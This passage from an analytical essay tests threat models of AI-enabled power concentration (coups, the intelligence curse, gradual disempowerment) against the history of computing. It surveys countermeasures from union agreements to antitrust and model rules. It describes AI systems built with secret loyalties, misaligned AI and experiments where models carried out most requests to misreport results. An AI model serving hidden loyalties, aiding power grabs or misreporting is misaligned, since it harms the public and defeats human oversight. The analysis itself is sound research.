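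These figures suggest concentration, but the leading supplier is not yet well entrenched. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) tracks AI suppliers using payment records from Ramp, a corporate card company. OpenAI had a long lead until Anthropic's growth accelerated in early 2026, and by the fall more businesses were paying Anthropic than OpenAI. Many businesses pay more than one supplier, which makes switching easier. The spending commitments could also become a weakness, because a supplier has to keep paying for its computers even if customers leave.

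AI may also help customers rely less on software suppliers. In the McKinsey survey, 32 percent of respondents said their organizations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. This takes business from software companies and gives customers more say over what their systems do. But these customers now rely on an AI company for the tool that builds and maintains those systems.

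Customers can avoid that dependence by using open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A customer that has downloaded one can keep using it whatever the developer does next. In late 2026, the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the leading closed models, and the leading companies had stronger models that they had not released. Amazon released an American alternative, Ergo, on December 1. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent.

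A city government can easily sort its mail or summarize its records with a model some months behind the best available, but a software company whose competitors use the best one may not be able to wait. Large open-weight models also need expensive computers, which many customers would still have to rent, quite possibly from Amazon.

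## Threat models of AI-enabled power concentration, tested against the record

Depending on a supplier is mostly a commercial problem while AI does only part of an organization's work. Some researchers expect a much bigger problem once AI can do nearly all of it, because a few people could then run a company, an army or an economy without needing anyone else. They have described several ways this could happen, which they call threat models, specifying who acts, by what means, and which safeguards they get past.

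*Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes three kinds of danger. The first is a power grab, in which someone uses AI to take control of an institution. The second is that economic forces could make a company or country so rich that it can ignore institutions altogether. The third is "epistemic interference", in which most people become unable to understand what is happening and organize against it, perhaps because they rely on AI advisers that favor the companies that built them. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on these risks.

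Research on computing since the 1950s can test these arguments' claims about who gains from a new system and how others resist it, but not the claims that depend on machines replacing most of a workforce, because no earlier system could do that.

### Seizing power with AI

In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described how a small group could use AI to carry out a coup. They identified three main risk factors. Leaders could have AI workforces that are loyal to them personally and not to the law. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems, which would then seem to work normally while serving that person. And a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at tasks such as hacking and military strategy. The argument has four premises:

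| Premise | Evidence from past computing |
|---|---|
| **Leaders who seize or abuse power have needed many people who could refuse** | Some support |
| **AI will be able to do those people's work, including soldiers' work** | None either way |
| **A few people will be able to decide whom the AI obeys** | Some support |
| **They will succeed before anyone can stop them** | Mostly against |

If all four are true, a small group could take over a state, even a long-established democracy.

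Bihar's state government depended so heavily on its district officials that it could not enforce its own payment rules until a computer bypassed those officials, and even then they got the system dropped. They were protecting their own cut of the money, so refusal by officials is not always good for the public. In Australia and the Netherlands, courts, legislators and journalists eventually stopped unlawful systems, though it took them years. People outside these systems still had enough power to reverse them, and a coup would have to remove that power too.

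The history of computing also supports the idea that people who control a system can usually make it serve them. It offers less support for the more exotic risk factors. The studies of cities, firms and welfare programs describe no system that secretly served its builder, although researchers could easily have missed one. Exclusive access has not lasted long in the AI market so far, except for models that companies keep to themselves, because open-weight models follow within months. But a lead of a few months could be enough to concentrate power if AI is improving very quickly.

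There is little precedent for a computer system suddenly transferring power. The shifts the Irvine researchers found were subtle, and facial recognition in China helped officials already in charge. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a threat model about governments losing control of the computers they rely on, cites research showing that democracies now erode more often through executives gradually taking more power than through classic coups. This slower route fits the history of computing much better. An elected leader who already controls an agency's systems could use them to monitor staff and replace people who object, one department at a time.

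### When states no longer need workers

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that governments and companies have two reasons to look after ordinary people. The first is that people are profitable. A state that builds good schools gets more productive taxpayers, and a company that offers good pay attracts better employees. The second is that people can threaten the powerful, by voting them out or rebelling. If AI does nearly all paid work, the first reason disappears, and people without money will also find it harder to make demands.

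Drago and Laine compare this future to countries that depend on oil or mineral revenue. People in these countries are often poorer than the national wealth would suggest, a pattern known as the resource curse. A government funded by natural resources has less reason to educate its citizens.

| Premise | Evidence from past computing |
|---|---|
| **Firms will replace their staff with AI, starting at the bottom** | Some support for the first step |
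| **AI will eventually do nearly all paid work** | None either way |
| **States and firms invest in people largely because it pays** | Very little; oil states give mixed evidence |
| **Votes and protests will not be enough to replace that incentive** | Some evidence against |

The conclusion is that the powerful will stop investing in most people, who will lose both their income and their influence.

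Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring juniors first, then cut jobs at higher and higher levels until only the executives remain. The fall in young workers' employment in AI-exposed occupations fits the first step. They also predict that some firms will put off layoffs until a recession or a bad quarter, as happened at Energy Inc. and in New City. But nothing in the earlier record suggests that the cuts must continue up to the top, and some cities added middle managers as they computerized.

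The oil states show that governments that do not need taxpayers can treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. From 1995 to 2014, both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and in each, one autocrat had ruled since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they think their survival depends on it.

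Norway used its oil money to build a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen, but it was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. Computers similarly helped a strong mayor in one American city and independent departments in another, so a new source of power can reinforce shared power as well as concentrated power.

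Brazil's voting machines are further evidence that votes matter. The machines allowed more poor people's votes to be counted, and states then spent more on health care, even though these voters had not become more productive. But their labor still had value, so the case does not show how a government would treat voters whose labor had none.

Drago and Laine reply that AI would be worse than oil. Oil runs out, and an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and its army, while AI could eventually do that work too. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil provides about 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies came to provide most of a government's revenue, it would be a sign that the curse was taking hold.

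### When money can buy talent

Drago and Laine make a related argument about private wealth. Talent is hard to buy today because investors who don't understand a field struggle to judge who is good at it, the best people are rare, and many of them care more about their work than their pay. So investors give large sums to startup founders instead of hiring a team to do the same thing. AI would remove these obstacles, because anyone who could afford the computing power could run many copies of an excellent AI researcher and have them work on whatever that person chose.

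If so, money would buy results much more reliably than it does now, and people who start with only their talent would lose their main way to rise. A venture fund might launch hundreds of AI-run companies without looking for founders. Drago and Laine doubt that governments would redistribute the wealth. They cite *The Great Leveler*, a history which argues that only total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics have greatly reduced inequality. They conclude that whoever has a lot of capital when this kind of AI arrives will have a permanent advantage.

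Research on firms partly supports this. Software helped large firms more than small ones, and industry leaders became harder to displace after 2000. But size and heavy spending on computers did not save Kmart, perhaps because buying systems is easier than developing the habits that make them useful. Drago and Laine could answer that a future Kmart would use AI to redesign the whole company. The disagreement is over whether AI can change how an organization works or only do tasks within it. Most firms' experience so far suggests that this change is slow and difficult, but these firms have been using AI that needs people to direct it.

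The claim that the advantage would be permanent needs much stronger evidence. 80,000 Hours describes an extreme case in which one company or country "outgrows" the rest of the world. Suppose a company earns 1 percent of the world's income, which no company did in 2025, and grows by 30 percent a year while everyone else grows by 3 percent. After *n* years, its income compared with everyone else's combined is

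(1/99) × (1.30/1.03)ⁿ

A leader growing 30 percent a year would earn half of the world's income after about 20 years and 99 percent after almost 40. Very few companies have stayed ahead for so long. Even at the rate seen up to 2015, when 82 percent of the largest American companies kept their place every five years, fewer than half would remain after 20 years. This record makes a permanent lead unlikely unless AI lets the leader grow much faster than 30 percent a year or prevents rivals from catching up.

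### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a future in which people lose power without anyone seizing it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) summarizes how this would happen in three areas. In the economy, people would lose their jobs and their part in business decisions. In culture, AI would produce much of what people consume and might learn to exploit human weaknesses. Governments would come to rely on AI so heavily that they worked well without real democratic participation.

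| Premise | Evidence from past computing |
|---|---|
| **Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to take part** | Some support |
| **Competition will push organizations to use AI instead of people** | Good support for firms, little for governments |
| **With fewer people taking part, institutions will drift away from what people want** | None either way |
| **Even the people in charge will lose influence, and no one will be able to restore it** | Mostly against |

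The result would be that humanity as a whole loses control of its future.

City governments rarely faced the kind of competition that ruined Kmart, but national governments compete militarily, so they may be under more pressure than cities were.

It is much harder to see why the leaders themselves would lose out. In past studies, the people who controlled a system usually gained from it, and when an incumbent such as Kmart lost, other people gained. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, makes a similar objection. It argues that even if nobody earned wages, some people would still own the companies, and AI could invest their money for them. People with money would still decide which culture to pay for. The heads of a few leading countries and AI companies could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to reach an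 agreement. It therefore predicts that power would end up with a small group of people unless AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers and users did not intend.

The notes also attempt a convincing version of the scenario. In it, about 20 leading AI companies in several parts of the world compete for customers who like flattering AI and do not want to hear about long-term risks. People begin to accept AI spending resources on its own projects, and anyone who objects loses money and status to people who don't. This is possible, but by the notes' estimate, if researchers solve alignment, it is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

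Other work from 2026 refines this argument. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI agents working alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, people could lose influence while keeping their jobs. This is easier to study than the full scenario because such teams already exist. *Why do we need social singularity?* points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes losing influence from losing it permanently, which requires that people have no realistic way to regain it. Depending on AI does not by itself meet that condition. Robodebt's victims, for example, were powerless for years but still had courts and elections.

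### An agency that needs 600 people

All these arguments depend on the assumption that AI will reduce leaders' need for other people's agreement, which earlier computers left mostly unchanged. A city manager could use a budget system to see which department was overspending, but still needed people to run the department. AI can do some of those people's work, so the manager may no longer need their agreement.

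Suppose an agency has 1,000 staff, and its leader wants them to carry out an unlawful order. The order will succeed if at least 600 of them comply. Now suppose AI replaces 500 of the staff and does whatever the leader asks.

| | Before | After AI replaces 500 staff |
|---|---|---|
| **People who must comply** | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| **People who must refuse to block the order** | 401 of 1,000 (40%) | 401 of 500 (80%) |

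Stopping the leader still takes 401 people, but they now have to come from a staff half the size. The leader did this without persuading anyone or replacing a majority of the agency.

The leader can do better by choosing whom to replace. Suppose only 100 of the original 1,000 staff would obey. If the leader replaces 500 of the other 900 with AI, the 100 loyal staff and the AI are enough to carry out the order. The leader would have to know who was likely to refuse, and AI could help with that too.

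The example treats all staff as interchangeable, but in real agencies they are not. If the order needs the signatures of 20 inspectors whom the law does not allow AI to replace, replacing 500 other people changes nothing. But 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a successful coup, because they persuaded other forces not to intervene. In such cases, the number of people who would actively resist matters more than the number who would obey.

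The AI might also refuse. If all 500 AI workers ran on the same model and it refused the order, the leader could not reach 600 even if all 500 people obeyed. Replacing staff with AI would then make the order harder to carry out. The outcome therefore depends on whether people and AI would refuse.

### Would people refuse, and would AI?

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a small scale in 13 experiments. In most of them, people reported die rolls and earned one cent per point reported, so they could earn more by lying.

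When people reported their own die rolls, about 95 percent were honest. Others delegated the reporting to a machine. About 75 percent were honest among those who had to write exact rules for it, such as "report a 6 when the roll is 2", and about 50 percent among those who trained it by choosing example data. Among those who set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, about 15 percent chose complete honesty. People were much more willing to cheat when they did not have to spell out the cheating, and an official who tells an AI system to "maximize recoveries" may be in a similar position.

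The researchers then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language and gave those instructions to both human and AI agents. The human agents earned more if they followed the instructions. The researchers repeated the comparison with a task in which people could underreport income to avoid a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out about 25 to 40 percent of the requests for complete cheating. The AI models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) carried out about 60 percent in the tax task and 95 percent in the die-roll task.

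In the agency example, at the highest of these rates, 400 of the original 1,000 staff would obey, and the order would fail. After AI replaced half of them, 675 would obey (475 AI workers and 200 people), and the order would succeed. At the lowest rates, 250 would obey before the change and 425 after it (300 AI workers and 125 people), so the order would fail both times.

But the lowest obedience rates may be less reassuring than they look, because copies of one model that receive the same order will probably respond in much the same way. That would make 500 copies less predictable as a group than a thousand people who decide separately. A 60 percent obedience rate could then mean a 60 percent chance that all 500 obey, and with 125 people they would total 625, which is enough.

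Köbis and colleagues also tested warnings against dishonesty, which generally helped. In the die-roll task, however, only GPT-4, the oldest model, mostly stopped cheating whatever the wording. The others kept cheating in most cases unless the user's own instructions ended with an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls. Such a ban could help an honest organization control its staff, but it would do little against the organization's leader, who could leave it out.

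These experiments show that human refusal is a real check even when it costs the person money, but they don't measure how strong that check would be in an actual power grab. The sums were tiny, and the human agents were online strangers with no boss to fear. Soldiers who refuse an order may risk prison or death, though they would also have much stronger moral reasons to refuse than people reporting dice rolls. The AI results are also dated, because newer models may refuse more often or be better at hiding what they do. And people do not always refuse when it matters, as in the Dutch benefits affair, where officials demanded ruinous repayments from families for years.

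### Suppliers, faster research and misaligned AI

The company that trains a model has a large influence over what the model will refuse to do. Unlike a mainframe's manufacturer, it can train its product to refuse a mayor's request to monitor city departments, or to carry out the request without telling anyone. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that AI makes a state more capable but also makes its leaders dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. Officials could keep signing decisions while the systems they rely on determine which decisions are possible.

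80,000 Hours illustrates this with a fictional company, Apex AI, that supplies a government council with its security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes blocking a merger that Apex wants, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. If this happened, we would have to ask whether the elected government or its supplier was the real incumbent, much as the Irvine researchers did with city councils and their managers.

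A supplier's independence can also protect the public, because a leader who rents a model cannot easily remove its refusals. Open-weight models remove both the dependence on a supplier and this protection, because a government that runs its own copy can retrain it not to refuse.

AI could also differ from earlier technology by speeding up its own development. Wal-Mart's inventory system helped the company sell more goods, but the system did not design a better version of itself. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the leading AI companies' code and doing a growing share of their research. 80,000 Hours warns that the first company to fully automate this research might pull far ahead, since each improvement would help it make the next one. It also acknowledges that the effect could be weak or fade quickly, in which case rivals would catch up. We can't tell from the history of computing which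 is more likely, but that history suggests checking whether leads grow over time. In 2026 the leading suppliers were still overtaking one another.

Misaligned AI fits the reinforcement thesis least of all. Every system in the earlier studies served someone's aims, even if badly. Robodebt was unlawful and often wrong, but it did what the government had built it to do. An AI system with goals of its own might serve neither its user nor its supplier, and control of computing decisions would then be worth very little. Anyone planning a coup with AI has particular reason to worry about this, because they would be removing the people who might notice the system's behavior and stop it. 80,000 Hours points out that this fear could discourage some people from trying.

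### If AI spreads like earlier technologies

AI-enabled power concentration could take much longer than the threat models suggest. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI can change the world as electricity and the internet did, without being a separate, superintelligent species. They mean this as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat AI.

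Their prediction depends on the slow steps between an invention and its effects. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* distinguish new methods from the products that use them, and early adoption from the later period when people adapt to the products. A model can do well on tests long before anyone builds a useful product with it. Companies then have to change how they work, and regulators may have to approve the product. In 2016, for example, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. According to the magazine Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has hired 55 percent more radiologists since Hinton's prediction, which he later withdrew.

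The history of computing supports this view. For years, Energy Inc. delayed using its systems to cut jobs, and online government was slow to start. If AI spreads this slowly, voters and legislators will have time to respond before most people lose their economic value.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal in this sense. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply on Narayanan and Kapoor's website, reports that Thompson accepted their argument about the economy because growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent. But he thought AI's risks were abnormal because it keeps gaining abilities that even its developers did not expect.

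AI has since become much more capable. By late 2026, it could do long software tasks and had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted that agents could work for very long periods. *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) criticizes Google for not releasing the code or instructions behind its demonstration, but counts the demonstration as further evidence that teams of agents can make progress on some long tasks with little or no human help.

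These advances make it much harder to argue that AI will remain a tool that needs constant direction. They are weaker evidence about how fast organizations will change. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls it strange that people moved toward the normal-technology thesis because one model, GPT-5, disappointed them. An impressive model should not refute the thesis either. Most executives still reported no effect on employment in 2026. But slow change so far does not prove that AI is like electricity. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor are too quick to infer from AI's gradual effects that it is continuous with earlier technologies. An AI that can do a whole job could spread slowly for ten years and still leave its owner needing far fewer people.

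The threat models also differ in how widely AI has to spread. The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment require AI to take over most of the economy, so slow adoption would delay both. A coup might require AI in only one army, or in the hands of a few people at one company. Narayanan and Kapoor exempt people who misuse AI from their argument about slow adoption, because an attacker does not have to reorganize a business first. Unlike a group that used AI to hack into existing systems, a group that hoped to take over an automated army would still have to wait for the army to automate, which the public might notice.

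## Countermeasures: what has changed who benefits

The people who decide how an organization uses its computers have usually gained from them, so a countermeasure should work best when it gives other people a share in those decisions. A right to be told about a new system does little for people who cannot change it. Similarly, noticing that an army is automating helps only if someone outside the army can influence what happens next.

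Unions, antitrust lawyers and legislators were trying to spread that control among more people long before generative AI. Their record is relevant to most of today's proposals, although none of them dealt with a machine that could replace most of a workforce.

### The Norwegian metalworkers

In 1970, the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union resolved to study new computer systems itself wherever managers would not cooperate. It worked with Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist at the Norwegian Computing Center who wanted workers to know as much about the technology as their employers did. *The Development of Computer Policies in Government, Political Parties, and Trade Unions* (Elgsaas and Hegna, 2009) describes how the union applied for public research money. The committee that handled the application met in the offices of the employers' association, and the employers tried to move the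 project to a technical institute they trusted more. The union resisted, and the project began in January 1971.

Nygaard soon worried that the researchers' reports would sit unread on shop stewards' shelves. By the end of the year, the project had redefined its results as anything the union did, with the project's support, to give members more influence over computing at work. The researchers wrote a textbook, and union members at four companies investigated questions that mattered to them. At Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, for example, they evaluated a new control system.

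The first agreement followed in 1973 or 1974 (accounts differ) at Viking-Askim, which wanted a computer system to control its tire production. With Nygaard's help, the local union won the right to be informed about computer systems and to take part in their design, introduction and use. The national federations of unions and employers signed a similar framework in 1975. In 1977, a Labour government with close ties to the unions wrote these rights into the Working Environment Act, which covered every enterprise in Norway. Nygaard said in 1980 that 90 percent of Norwegian workplaces had technology agreements (The Press, *Agreements on new technology ‘still few’*, 1980).

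It is much less clear that the agreements changed who made decisions. Elgsaas and Hegna credit the unions' involvement with keeping the arrival of computers in Norway mostly free of conflict. But Elgsaas had sat on the project's steering committee, and a lack of conflict could also mean that employers were getting what they wanted. In *The Collective Resource Approach*, Kraft and Bansler (1992) reviewed the Norwegian project and its successors in Sweden and Denmark and concluded that they had not greatly affected daily practice. Local unions had too little time and expertise, and they usually joined after managers had made the important decisions. Many union officials also feared that working with radical researchers would damage their long cooperation with employers.

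Andersen and Kraemer (1994) write in *Information Technology and Transitions in the Public Service* that Scandinavian employees had a legal right to information, but that no general rule gave them influence over technological change and "the employers have the last word". But they also list the influence of workers and unions among the reasons Scandinavian governments had computerized relatively slowly. The unions may have been better at delaying systems than at redesigning them.

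In the early 1980s, printers and researchers from several Nordic countries tried redesign in a project called UTOPIA. They specified a computer system for laying out newspapers and a more democratic way of organizing the work. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet took the technology, but its managers rejected the new way of working, and the journalists' union opposed it too. The supplier ran out of money before it had a commercial product.

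The project worked for the printers' union, but Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1995), in *User Participation and Democracy*, found little sign that it had considered the typists who keyed in the journalists' copy. They point out that the typists, most of them women, could have benefited from the new system by taking over some of the printers' tasks. A union that gains control of computing can use it to protect its own members from other workers, much as a department head can.

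Norwegian workers still have these rights, but in a 2022 survey a quarter of them said they had lost influence, according to Nordic Labour Journal's *25 per cent of Norwegian workers say they have lost influence*. A medical association official blamed the fact that representatives joined the process late, the same weakness Kraft and Bansler had described thirty years earlier.

### German works councils

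German law gives employees something closer to a veto. Staff in any workplace with at least five employees can elect a works council, and since the early 1970s an employer has needed the council's agreement to introduce technical devices designed to monitor employees. Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* (2021) explains that the Federal Labour Court applies this rule to any device suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer wants it for. Most office software records who did what and when, so the rule covers it as well as cameras and time clocks.

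If the two sides cannot agree, an arbitration board decides, according to Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act*. Each side appoints the same number of members, and they share an independent chair who votes only to break a tie. The employer pays for the board. Arbitration changes control of computing decisions more than anything in the Norwegian agreements, because an employer can't simply ignore the council and go ahead.

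The court treats the veto as a right of defense, so a council can shape the time-recording system its employer has chosen but does not get to choose the system. The veto also covers monitoring, not job losses, though a council may be able to use it as leverage over jobs. Employers complain about something similar. The law firm Luther writes that some councils obstruct new software just to exercise their rights.

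German works councils could already bring in an outside expert, but only when they needed one. Since June 2021, the law has presumed that need whenever a council has to assess AI to do its job, though the council and the employer must still agree on the details. Bitkom, which represents digital companies, objected that this would slow AI down and be very expensive. It wanted outside experts only where a firm had no expertise of its own. But a firm's own experts work for the employer, and Norwegian unions had complained about such experts in the 1970s. At a parliamentary hearing on the law, specialists disagreed over whether it would strengthen works councils (Bundestag, 2021).

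No one has yet measured the effects of the 2021 law well. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, in *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, surveyed managers and works councils in 2024 and 2025, and both times found that the two sides cooperated over AI in some firms and fought over it in others. Three-quarters of the managers and two-thirds of the councils saw productivity gains, but only a minority of firms had used them to cut staff, according to the study's German edition, *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt*. *Mehr Arbeit, weniger Jobs?* (2026) analyzes another survey of works councils, which found slightly more jobs two years after AI arrived.

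The second survey cannot show whether the councils were responsible, because it covered only workplaces that had employee representatives. Executives in several countries were also reporting little effect on employment, including in places where workers have no such rights.

### Workers on company boards

Economists have measured the effects of another German right, worker representation on company boards, much more carefully. Companies with 500 to 2,000 employees must give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the executives. Larger companies must give them half, but shareholders keep the deciding vote.

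Until 1994, stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees also had to reserve a third of their board seats for workers. The government then dropped the rule for corporations founded after August 10 of that year but kept it for older ones. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared firms founded just before and after that date, which were otherwise similar, and used limited liability companies as a further control. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer 2026) summarizes the results. Board seats had no detectable effect on wages, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than about 4 percent. Workers' share of revenue did not change either. Contrary to critics' predictions, investment did not suffer, and firms with worker directors had, if anything, slightly more capital.

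In Finland, a 1991 law on worker representation in firms with at least 150 employees led to small wage gains and larger gains in productivity. Ten reforms across Europe had no clear effect on national wage growth or on labor's share of income, though country-level estimates are much less precise.

Jäger and Schoefer's first explanation is that these laws give workers little formal authority, since shareholders can always outvote them. That is what the test of control would predict. They add that many European workplaces already consult workers informally, and that other institutions, such as industry-wide wage bargaining, may solve the problems that board seats would address.

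We cannot infer from these results how much workers benefit from a works council's veto over software. Worker directors seldom decide which systems a firm buys, and a council might win limits on surveillance without changing anyone's wages.

### IBM and the antitrust cases

Workers bargain with their employer, but the employer may depend on a supplier. In the early 1950s, IBM supplied about 90 percent of American punched-card machines and would only lease them. Because IBM owned the machines it supplied, it could decide who repaired them and what customers attached to them. The Justice Department sued in 1952, and IBM settled in January 1956 by accepting a consent decree, a court order that both sides agree to.

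The decree required IBM to sell its machines as well as lease them, on comparable terms, and to license its patents. IBM also had to supply parts to owners and independent repairers. Customers could now own their computers and choose who maintained them. In the 1960s, leasing companies bought IBM's machines and rented them out for less than IBM charged.

IBM nevertheless kept roughly 70 percent of the computer market through the 1960s. A government decree against the telephone monopoly AT&T in the same month suggests why sharing patents was not enough. It required AT&T to license its existing patents free of charge. The economist Martin Watzinger and colleagues found that this produced a lasting rise in innovation by other firms outside telecommunications, but not within it, where AT&T could still shut competitors out.

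Software changed more. Until the end of the 1960s, IBM included programs, training and help from engineers in the price of its hardware. Customers paid for IBM's programs whether they wanted them or not, so few people could make a living selling better ones. In June 1969, five months after the Justice Department filed a second lawsuit, IBM announced that it would charge for most of these separately. Historians disagree about how much the lawsuit contributed to this decision, because IBM's software costs were also rising fast, but its lawyers had warned that the old arrangement would be hard to defend in court.

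Independent software companies grew quickly in the 1970s, and customers could choose programs without consulting IBM. The lawsuit lasted until 1982, when the government dropped it as without merit. By then, IBM had launched a personal computer with an Intel processor and a Microsoft operating system, which Microsoft remained free to sell to others. Rivals built compatible machines. Within about a decade Microsoft and Intel had more control over the PC than IBM did, and in 1998 the government sued Microsoft.

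This is the clearest case of a countermeasure helping to take control away from a dominant supplier. IBM accepted it because the alternative might have been a breakup. The record also shows that antitrust is slow and can let a new company become dominant. An equivalent for AI might stop a company that rents out computing power from favoring its own models on those machines. That would give customers more choice of supplier, but it would not help the employees or citizens on whom those customers used the AI.

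### Experts for the legislature

City councils lost influence in the 1970s partly because executives had computer-generated figures and the councils did not. The US Congress had the same problem with federal agencies, and in 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, chose what the office studied. The office grew to about 200 staff and cost a little over $20 million a year by the end. It produced some 750 studies, which set out options rather than recommending one.

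The office gave Congress expertise independent of the agencies that Congress was meant to oversee. In 1994, for example, it examined the Social Security Administration's plan to put networked computers in its field offices and questioned whether the agency had worked out how the computers would improve its service. A committee that relied on the agency's briefings would have had trouble raising that question.

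But the office had no power to act on its findings, and Congress could close it at any time. Republicans abolished it after taking control of Congress in 1995, to show that they would cut their own spending first. The executive branch lost a rival without having to do anything. Critics said the office's studies took too long and duplicated work done elsewhere, and some Republicans thought it leaned toward the Democrats. An attempt to revive it in 2019 failed, although Congress's audit agency set up a smaller science and technology team that year.

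Legislatures have since begun to use AI. In September 2025, eighteen months after banning Microsoft's Copilot from staff computers, the US House of Representatives announced that as many as 6,000 staff would get it for a year. The Senate approved several commercial chatbots for official work in 2026. Italy's Chamber of Deputies presented its own AI tools in 2025, including one that helps members draft amendments.

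An assistant that summarizes bills may save a small staff a lot of time, but to see how a ministry's AI picks people to investigate, they still need access to that system and someone who understands it. Congress also buys its AI from companies that sell to the agencies it oversees, so its added capacity has not made it much more independent.

### Who would have to agree

Most proposals for AI need the consent of someone who already has power. 80,000 Hours argues that they may still get it, because most powerful people would also lose if one small group took over. A company that doubts it will win the race may accept limits on everyone, including itself. This reasoning is strongest while several companies are close together and weakens once one of them expects to win.

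| Proposal | Who must agree | Why they might |
|---|---|---|
| **Access for several branches of government and outsiders** | AI companies and the executive | Each fears that a rival will have exclusive access |
| **Rules against helping power grabs** | The developer | Customers and staff want a model that nobody can turn on them |
| **Open-weight release** | One developer | It takes business from a leading competitor |
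| **Outside audits** | The developer, unless a law requires them | Customers and regulators trust outsiders more |
| **Protection for staff who object** | Legislators or the company | Problems come to light earlier |
| **Collective bargaining** | Employers or AI companies | They still need people's work or new data |
| **Public regulation** | Legislators | Voters want it, and companies want to sell in the market |

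### Access, and the risk of misuse

80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best AI widely when this is safe, and otherwise giving access to several trusted parties, such as Congress and independent auditors, so that no one is far ahead of the rest. It also suggests building data centers in democracies outside the United States, and writing contracts between AI companies and governments so that neither gets too much influence.

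Closer government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for a company to seize power, but the main risk is that it could make it easier for an official to do so. That is a good reason to give access to a legislature and the courts as well as to a president's staff. The history of the Office of Technology Assessment suggests they would also need experts whose jobs are hard to abolish.

Others object that wide access would give more people dangerous abilities. A model that helps a small country defend its networks can also help a criminal attack them, and one that helps biologists may help someone make a weapon. 80,000 Hours accepts that fewer people could misuse AI if only one developer had the most dangerous kind, and that a developer without competitors would be under less pressure to neglect safety.

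Sharing AI with institutions that check each other is different from giving it to everyone. For example, a court's technical staff could examine a powerful model without the public being able to download it. Wider access also helps people defend themselves, for instance by finding flaws in their own software before attackers do. A race to become the one developer in control could make companies and governments more reckless. Safeguards, regulation and international agreements would make a monopoly unnecessary for managing misuse if they worked, though they may not.

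This answers the objection fairly well for controlled sharing. It works much less well for open-weight models, because nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and users can train away its refusals. Releasing the weights does pass the test of control, but the best open models still trail the leaders. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) adds that people need capital to profit from open models. Releasing a somewhat weaker model spreads useful abilities at lower risk, but it also does less to offset the leaders' advantage.

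### Rules for the model

Leaders have traditionally needed soldiers and officials who could refuse an order, and some developers want AI to refuse as well. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have required, and to refuse to help with them even if the request comes from Anthropic. When judging whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude is to consider whether the process is fair, the power remains accountable and people are acting openly. The constitution forbids only a few things outright, including helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society.

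A rule like this limits what customers can do, but the developer still controls the rule. The constitution also tells Claude not to undermine human oversight, so Claude may refuse a task but should not resist retraining. This is sensible, since a model with flawed values would be dangerous if nobody could correct it, but it means Anthropic could remove the rule if its leaders changed their minds. The constitution also covers only the models that Anthropic offers for general access. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* therefore recommends monitoring how AI companies use models internally and restricting access to versions that follow any instruction.

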